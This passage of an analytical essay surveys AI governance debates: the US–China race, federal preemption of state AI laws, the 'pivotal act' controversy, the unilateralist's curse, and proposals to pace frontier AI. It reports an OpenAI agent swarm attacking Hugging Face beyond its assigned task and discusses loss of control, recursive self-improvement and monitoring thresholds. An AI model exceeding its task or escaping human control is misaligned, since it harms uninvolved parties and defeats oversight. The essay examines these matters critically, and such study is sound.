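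President Trump made the same comparison in Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The order describes a race for technological dominance and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its measures are more modest. The Department of Energy is to link the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, use them to train AI models, and apply the models to problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department had 270 days to show the system working on at least one problem. The order does not set out to build superintelligence or take over any company, and the work depends on funding from Congress. A government can therefore try to outpace China without removing rules or cancelling hearings.

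### Overriding state AI laws

The race argument has most directly affected the American states, which have passed most of the country's AI laws. A trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that 50 different sets of rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power*, 2026). He proposed preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

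The table draws on two Broadband Breakfast articles from 29 November 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*.

| Date | Attempt | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year freeze on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate struck it out, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365: a Justice Department task force sues states, and states with "onerous" AI laws lose some broadband money | In force, but no court has ruled on the task force's case for preemption |
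| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | Draft House bill with a three-year freeze on state regulation of AI development | Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
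| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports | Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress is unlikely to revive a broad freeze (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But the White House has sometimes got its way without a federal statute. In February 2026 it told the Utah Senate's majority leader that a Republican's AI bill was "unfixable". The bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In Colorado, the legislature replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled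 on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

These methods differ in how far they bypass the public. Preemption by Congress moves a decision from one elected legislature to another, and Americans can vote out the legislators who make it. An executive order that withholds money until states drop their laws comes much closer to bypassing the public. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* (2025) that an executive order alone cannot block state laws.

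Industry also has an argument for uniform rules that doesn't depend on China. Matt Schruers, the trade group's chief executive, says conflicting requirements and definitions burden small companies most (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In return for the freeze on state lawmaking, the June draft would have required large developers to publish safety plans and open their records to independent auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). Both the audits and the freeze would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A freeze does the most harm if the technology moves as fast as race advocates say.

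The administration has also opposed a state law with no obvious connection to the AI race. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's free-speech challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people (Constantin, 2026, in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

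### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the race advocates' premises but draw the opposite conclusion. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. If both hold, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have good reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike.

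Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might fail to grasp what is at stake, which contradicts the second assumption. The United States might hide the project, which is hardly possible at the scale required. Or China might think it could still win, which requires a close race. The third is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who says a close race leaves no time for safety. A two-year lead would give the United States that time but also give China a reason to strike.

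Even a country that won the race would face two more dangers. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if its abilities grow very fast, and that is when its makers are most likely to lose control of it. If they kept control, they would hold enormous power at home as well as abroad, having built the system in secret and without public input.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning a race but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. To illustrate the difference with invented scores, suppose a country gets 4 points if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it alone holds back. If q is the chance that the rival races, holding back scores 4 − 3q on average and racing scores 3 − q, so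 holding back is better when q is below one half. If racing alone instead scored 4 and mutual restraint scored 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would score one point more whatever the rival did.

A race advocate can accept this model and still want to race. If holding back alone means permanent subjection to a dictatorship, and so scores −9 instead of 1, holding back is better only when q is below one twelfth, or about 8%. The United States would have to be almost certain of China's restraint, which makes inspection very important.

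Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect cheating, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is doubtful, since the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were versions of one model. Aschenbrenner also estimates that at least half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, which inspectors would struggle to find. He notes that the arms control of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so cheating could gain little, whereas cheating to reach superintelligence first could bring an overwhelming advantage. His objection is strong against a promise without verification, but it doesn't make the race any safer.

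### Does deregulation make a country safer?

*The Manhattan Trap* addresses a race to superintelligence, but many politicians who talk of a race with China want only a general lead in technology. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, responds to them in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and examines whether giving up safeguards for speed would bring the security they promise.

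Abiri first disputes that a lead would last. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country that drops a safeguard to gain a few months may end up with neither the safeguard nor the lead. Aschenbrenner answers that much of the lead is lost to theft, and that tighter security would preserve it. But he wants extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, which would burden the laboratories more than most of the rules Congress has considered. The gap also measures current products, so it is weak evidence of what would happen once AI systems began improving themselves.

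Abiri also argues that rules don't slow innovation much. He says that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors and that companies report well-designed governance helps them work faster. He is less convincing here because much of the research concerns environmental regulation, where firms had decades to adapt.

His argument about security is better. Without safeguards, he expects more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. Race advocates reply, correctly, that American rules don't bind Chinese developers. The order against Fable 5, for example, could not apply to Kimi K2.7. But some safeguards work no matter who built the model. If a company that sells synthetic DNA checks its orders for dangerous sequences, it can stop a terrorist as easily whether the recipe came from a Chinese or an American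 system.

The administration has not always put the race first. In December 2025, the month of Trump's order against state AI laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records of approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Even so, it is hard to defend selling AI chips to China while arguing that a transparency law would put the country at too great a disadvantage.

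### Rivalry without a monopoly

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They accept that the United States and China are rivals, and they want America to stay strong. They recommend making advanced chips in the United States, bringing AI into the armed forces, and keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states. But they oppose a Manhattan Project-style bid for superintelligence because it assumes that rivals would let one country gain permanent control over them.

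Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to resort to sabotage. A state that saw a rival close to a monopoly could spy on the project, covertly spoil its training runs, attack the power supply of its data centres, and in the end bomb them. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities. They rely on the threat of attack to deter states from sprinting ahead, while Katzke and Futerman see the same threat as a reason to negotiate limits.

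If they are right, the race argument loses much of its urgency. A country that cannot safely rush to gain a monopoly gains less by skipping public debate, and has time to write domestic AI rules. But citizens would have little say in the standoff itself, because spies and military planners would manage it, often in secret.

Race advocates can reply that sabotage is unreliable. A rival may not know how close a project is, especially if the breakthrough is an algorithm, and an attack on American soil could start a war between nuclear powers. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that each side would have a strong incentive to disable the other's computing clusters before falling permanently behind. He proposed guarding the data centres and offering China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. But China would have a strong reason to attack until the offer came, and would then have to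 trust a country that could soon disarm it.

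## The case for a decisive act by a small group

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks nobody yet knows how to control a sufficiently powerful AI, although people who want to win the AI race assume that the winner could. He expects the first such AI that its makers cannot control to kill everyone, whichever country builds it. He thinks a lead is useful mainly because it gives a careful developer a short time to stop everyone else from building one. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that someone would have to do this in one drastic step, a pivotal act.

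### Yudkowsky's argument

His argument begins with how quickly the technology spreads. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expected that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too, and that weaker ones would follow. If the leading developers all agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the danger, unless both hardware and software stopped improving worldwide. He thought even that agreement was unlikely, because people who openly scorned AI safety ran some of the large laboratories.

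Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer must use its system, while it has few competitors or none, to keep everyone else from building a lethal one. Making something harmless is not enough, because a sponge is also very safe but does nothing to prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later. He also thinks no mild action would be enough. If a weak, safe AI could stop rival developers, people could probably stop them already, and they can't, because the rivals are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. He thinks having an AI post well-informed arguments on social media would be welcome but would not stop anyone.

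Yudkowsky's example of an act that would be enough is "burn all GPUs". He says in the same passage that he does not advocate it, because a machine able to do it would be needlessly hard to make safe. He uses it as a slight overestimate of the power required, and he chose an example he could disown because he expected the public to find every real candidate unacceptable. It is therefore unfair to call it his plan, but it does show the scale he has in mind. In an act on that scale, a few people would override the property rights and laws of every country at once.

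Weaker models easily matched Fable 5's exploit demonstration. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that abilities spread quickly, because writing one exploit is very far from being able to destroy the world.

The argument depends on the small group being competent, and Yudkowsky himself doubts that any is. He thinks that developers must get such a system right on the first try, since a failure would leave nobody to try again, and that they are not on course to do so. He would accept a system that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he expects the alternative to be the death of everyone. A parliament would probably not approve those odds, and he doubts that any project can meet them. The essay therefore does not justify action by any existing company, though someone who reads only the first half might think it does.

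Many AI researchers reject an earlier step in this argument, that someone must prevent every dangerous AI from ever existing. They expect governments and large companies to keep a sizeable lead over everyone else, so that their stronger systems could contain a dangerous newcomer by denying it money, computers and human help. Yudkowsky thinks a superhuman system could kill everyone before anyone noticed a conflict, which would leave no time to contain it.

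Another objection is that designing a solution is a small part of most engineering. Even a superhuman designer would need parts, factories and repeated tests, which take months or years and are hard to hide. A government that noticed would probably seize the project before the group could act, and would then make the decision itself.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Yudkowsky's case rests on claims about AI, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some technology may be too dangerous for the world as we now govern it. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had found in the 1930s that anyone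 could make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Even in his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under harsh policing.

Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a grave crime, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to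 be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

Bostrom then considers possible remedies. Giving up technological research altogether is unrealistic. Keeping dangerous discoveries secret fails when other people can rediscover them, and controlling materials fails when the materials are common. Deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die. The other measures each help with some technologies, but he finds only two that protect in general. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to settle the gravest disputes between states. In a footnote, he suggests that AI might require such governance because the leading developer in a race to superintelligence might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone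 willing to take greater risks.

His picture of preventive policing is deliberately disturbing. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when the software flags something. He estimates the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He adds that the capacity to stabilise the world need not rely on fully legitimate means, although legitimacy may matter for other reasons. He also argues that the system would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby, because countries can take decades to agree on a treaty, while the warning before a catastrophe might last only days or hours.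 He admits that building such a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key.

People who cite Bostrom as an advocate of global surveillance go further than he does. He offers one reason in favour, says almost nothing about the reasons against, and declines to judge the balance. His argument from time also leaves more room for the public than Yudkowsky's. If the system has to exist before the crisis, legislators can debate it while things are calm, and Bostrom thinks a well-meant project begun in calm might prevent a worse one begun in panic. He suggests that several independent bodies should have to agree before anyone could use the system. But a black-ball technology cannot be uninvented, so a power that exists to guard against one has no natural end, which is the problem Rossiter saw with the atomic bomb.

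In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. His doubt matters because Bostrom says the strength of the reason he gives is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

### Critch's objections

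Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who also thinks AI could cause human extinction, argued against the pivotal act in two posts in 2022. In the first, he laid out the argument for it as he had often heard it. In this argument, AI could kill everyone, and if the first group to build a safe and powerful system leaves other projects alone, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The first group should therefore use its system to shut the others down by force. By force, Critch meant methods that violate other people's property or norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt.

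Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would say disaster results if "the world", rather than "the group", leaves the other projects alone. The conclusion then no longer follows, because someone else could stop those projects. A company close to building such a system would first have other startling results to show. It could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those people could help write and enforce rules. Critch does think humanity should develop the means to disable runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he objects to the developers planning to do it themselves.

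He spends most of his first post on the harm that the intention does before anyone acts on it. A laboratory that plans to disable its rivals must hire people willing to do that. They will tend to distrust outsiders, and as staff come and go they will come to distrust one another. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. Former employees will tell other companies, which will fear for their safety and race harder. The developers in the race will then have less time to make their systems safe.

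Advocates of a pivotal act usually treat p, the chance in the opening inequality that the harm arrives before deliberation ends, as a fact about the world that they only respond to. If Critch is right, a group that plans such an act raises p whether or not it ever acts.

In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes an alternative. He agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course and that no weak and safe act could bring it about. He concludes that no single institution should attempt it. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could shut down any computers that seemed to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part of it. He thinks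 the process would be safer, because it would change the world piece by piece, and easier, because it would alarm fewer people, but he does not predict that it will succeed.

### Replies to Critch

Yudkowsky replied beneath the second post with hostile questions about what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, who would run the system, and how anyone could be sure that the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are frightening, and that a proposal can sound less frightening just because it is vague. This is a fair criticism of the example, because devices that could disable rogue AI anywhere would need enormous amounts of monitoring, and somebody would have to decide what counted as rogue. But his questions are at least as hard for a single laboratory,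 which would also have to answer them without consulting anyone else.

Yudkowsky was equally blunt about the first post. He called Critch's hope that humanity would develop such emergency powers obviously impossible in real life, and challenged him to try something easier first by getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Their main disagreement is that Critch thinks evidence can persuade governments in time, while Yudkowsky thinks governments have failed at easier problems and will fail at this one.

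Other defenders of pivotal acts accept that a project which renounces drastic action is less likely to cause a disaster, but argue that one may still be more likely to happen because a less careful project will build similarly powerful AI next. By the same reasoning, each extra check on the most careful developer is dangerous if it lets a reckless one catch up. This is the race argument with a careless company in place of China. It depends on the developer's own judgement that it is the careful one, and its rivals probably think the same of themselves.

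Some of them also object to the stigma Critch wanted to attach to the idea. If such an act ever proves necessary, they say, people should have spent years discussing it openly instead of improvising in a panic. They want to look for gentler versions. One proposal is to run fast computer emulations of outstanding thinkers, who could monitor the world's AI projects and intervene only where they saw danger. That would do less damage than destroying hardware, but it would put an unelected body in permanent charge of deciding who may build AI. Open discussion is also difficult, because rivals and governments who knew that a project planned to disable them would try to stop it.

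A member of DeepMind's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote in 2022 that most of the team thought the world was unlikely to need a discrete, transforming action by a small group. They also disliked the framing for reasons like Critch's. People who work for a leading developer have an obvious motive to disown such a plan in public, but the team mainly doubted that such an action would be needed, and this is the point on which Yudkowsky's argument is most open to question.

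### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten well-meaning groups could each carry out a pivotal act that would be a mistake. Each group judges independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the act is good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. In general, if each of N groups errs with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

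| Groups able to act | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 5% | Each errs 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 96% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, each agent sees the true value of an action plus a random error. When the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent wrongly approves about 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about one half. The most optimistic agent's judgement determines whether the action happens, even if the average judgement is excellent. Auctions have the same problem, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

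One of the historical examples that Bostrom and his co-authors give resembles an urgency argument. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's own bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether he did wrong.

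Three assumptions limit what the formula shows about AI. First, the result depends on how many groups can act. Yudkowsky pictures a moment when only one or a few could, but he also expects five more within two years. Second, the groups must err independently. If they have all read the same essays, they may make the same mistake, and in the extreme case the chance of a mistaken act stays at 5% however many groups there are. Third, the action must be worth the same whoever takes it. A pivotal act is worth far more if the group's AI obeys the group, and a group that overrates its own safety work is more likely to go ahead, so a mistaken act is more likely to come from a group unfit to attempt it.

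A defender of pivotal acts can point out that the unilateralist's curse applies equally to anyone who can block a good plan. If a treaty needs ten states and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, it fails about 40% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors make this point themselves, citing vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as one example. The curse is therefore a reason against requiring unanimous consent as well as against acting unilaterally.

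Under their remedy, the principle of conformity, people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their evidence with the others, raise their own standard of proof, or keep their opinion but defer in their actions, for example by holding a vote. In one version of the model, someone judging alone should require a clearly positive estimate before acting when one other agent could act, and an estimate nearly twice as high when three others could. In the paper's simulations, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

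If only those able to act can vote, millions of people who would live with the result have no say. The paper notes that this rule also skews the vote by excluding people who could have developed the ability but stopped because they thought the action unwise. This applies closely to AI, where a vote among the leading laboratories would exclude any that had held back out of caution.

The objection Bostrom and his co-authors take most seriously is that history seems to favour mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as evidence against their principle. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures,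 and that Ellsberg might have won if outsiders had been able to vote. Ellsberg's leak also differs from a pivotal act because it gave the public information it could use to decide about the war, whereas a pivotal act would settle the matter before the public could decide.

### Could people consent afterwards?

Defenders often compare the small group to a fire brigade, which puts out the fire first and hears opinions later. The comparison works for speed but not for authority. Voters or their representatives created the fire brigade, set its powers in advance and can dismiss its chief. An AI project that acted on its own judgement would have no such mandate, and while everyone can see a fire, the danger the project acted on might be visible only to its staff.

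People sometimes approve of a decision after the event, but their approval has little value as consent if they cannot check the reasons or safely refuse. A patient who was unconscious when surgeons operated can thank them when she wakes up. Her thanks mean something because she can ask another doctor whether she needed the operation, and sue if she didn't. Checking and challenging the decision would both be difficult after a successful pivotal act. The catastrophe would never have happened, so the world would look much as it would have if there had been no danger. People would have to rely on the group's own account, and the group would hold the most powerful technology in existence.

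A defender can answer that if the group is right about the danger and does nothing, everyone dies, and nobody consented to that either. This is true, so consent alone cannot settle the matter. But it doesn't make the group's estimate of the danger more reliable, or justify its members being the ones to act on it.

Some defenders would limit the damage by keeping the act narrow. The group would stop dangerous AI, leave the political system alone and let humanity decide the rest. That would be better than using its power to remake society. Yet the act fails if it only delays the disaster, so someone or something must keep enforcing the restriction for as long as people can build AI. If voters could lift it, a reckless government could too. The public could therefore decide almost everything except the question on which the group overruled it.

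Consent given in advance is more promising. A legislature could authorise a public body to shut down a runaway system under stated conditions, much as it authorises a fire brigade. That fits Critch's distinction between having an emergency power and leaving AI companies to hold it. The deeper objection, that people have a right to take part in decisions that bind them, belongs to democratic theory.

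### Yudkowsky's turn to governments

Yudkowsky has since focused his public advocacy on persuading states. In March 2023 he wrote in Time magazine that governments should shut down large AI training runs everywhere, track GPU sales and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

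His view of the danger has hardly changed. In 2022 he accepted that a complete worldwide halt in hardware and software progress would remove the deadline, but he treated it as unachievable. Since he also thinks that nobody can build a system safe enough for a pivotal act, his argument leaves a halt as the only option. In his view, a national AI project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted would not solve the problem, because the state would be building the uncontrollable system.

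A treaty is not a shortcut if legislatures approve it and pass the laws that carry it out. It could also count as a pivotal process in Critch's sense, with each country shutting down or inspecting its own data centres. But it has the weakness the curse predicts, because one capable state could defeat it by refusing to join. The threat of force is meant to deal with such a state. Its citizens would then face a decision that other countries' legislatures had made without them, perhaps after full debate.

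## The case for slowing AI so that politics can catch up

Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid superintelligence because he expects it to kill everyone. Others are less certain of the danger but still think AI is advancing faster than the law. They point out that companies decide how fast to build new models, so governments that cannot make laws faster can slow the companies down instead of bypassing the public.

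### From the pause letter to the employees' letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, which said that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It called on developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules and helping policymakers set up regulators. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, within four months.

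The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) dropped the fixed period and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is unusual, because most proposals to slow AI would let development resume once it was safe, whether or not the public wanted it. Under the statement, the public could refuse superintelligence even if it understood the technology and believed it was safe. But the statement does not explain how to measure public support, and an opinion poll, a referendum and a vote in Congress could easily produce different results.

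In July 2026 employees of the leading AI laboratories published their own open letter about the pace of development. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that the industry was not taking safety seriously enough. His resignation led other employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to warn publicly of catastrophic risks, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*.

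### Amodei's three essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began 2026 hoping that politics would speed up. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the political system to Treebeard, the wise, treelike creature in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei thinks governments often have good reason to be slow, because their powers are so serious. But he warned that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

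Amodei said he had not asked for strict laws earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst of them. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety tests. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from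 AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

Anthropic published the essay the same week it released Fable 5. By that Friday the Commerce Department had forced the model offline, using a power that had none of the protections Amodei had asked for.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the task they had been given. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

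Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that society must have a say in how AI is used and that slowing down would give it time to deliberate.

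This only partly answers the 2023 letter. Its signatories wanted time for regulators as well as researchers, and a government can set up and staff an agency before anyone knows exactly what the agency will have to forbid.

Amodei wrote that because laws take time and AI moves quickly, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislators work on theirs, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This is a mild urgency argument, since he did not ask Congress to stand aside, but companies that agree on standards first will shape what legislators later treat as normal.

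On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test the models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in banks.
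4. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
5. The government could stop the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, so that people could test the model and improve its safeguards. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), he likened the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction under control. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement and the successor does the same. He thinks today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon.

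He would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies that obeyed the new rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate, strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). These provisions would rule out the broad freeze on state laws that race advocates have sought.

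Common Dreams reports that three AI safety researchers object to the principles themselves. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says the proposed waits would let AI progress accelerate dramatically and bring the industry dangerously close to full self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to judge a model's future dangers reliably, so testing models one by one could give reckless companies "a stamp of approval". The second objection is more serious because longer waits would address Yoon's concern but would not improve the tests.

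### Limits by agreement and limits by law

Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They argued that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if it was perfectly aligned with its makers' intentions. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

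Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives the correct next words an average probability (geometric mean) of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better models score lower. The measure is precise but a strange basis for a public rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also does not directly measure how far a model surpasses people, which is what the limits are supposed to control.

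Altman and Brockman call the final limit a question "that society must answer", but they propose no law, agency or vote for answering it. In September, Altman had welcomed a federal framework with uniform safety requirements for the most advanced models. Their November post is less specific about what government should do, although it concerns a larger decision.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which contains the measures Sanders described in his speech of 2 December. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and halt advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed. Regulators could break up companies that broke the law, and courts could imprison their executives for decades. TechRadar reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in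 January 2027.

In the speech he cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. He also said that 81% of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, and that 46 of the 47 communities that voted on data centres chose to restrict or halt new ones (Hindustan Times). These figures show that many people want restrictions, but a vote against a local data centre may have more to do with electricity prices than with superintelligence.

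Computers already exceed human abilities in many narrow tasks, so under the ban officials would have to decide when a general model had become superintelligent. That would give them a great deal of power, even though the law sounds absolute.

| Proposal | What Congress would decide | What it would leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A moratorium, if laboratories refused to pause | Laboratories would pause and write safety rules |
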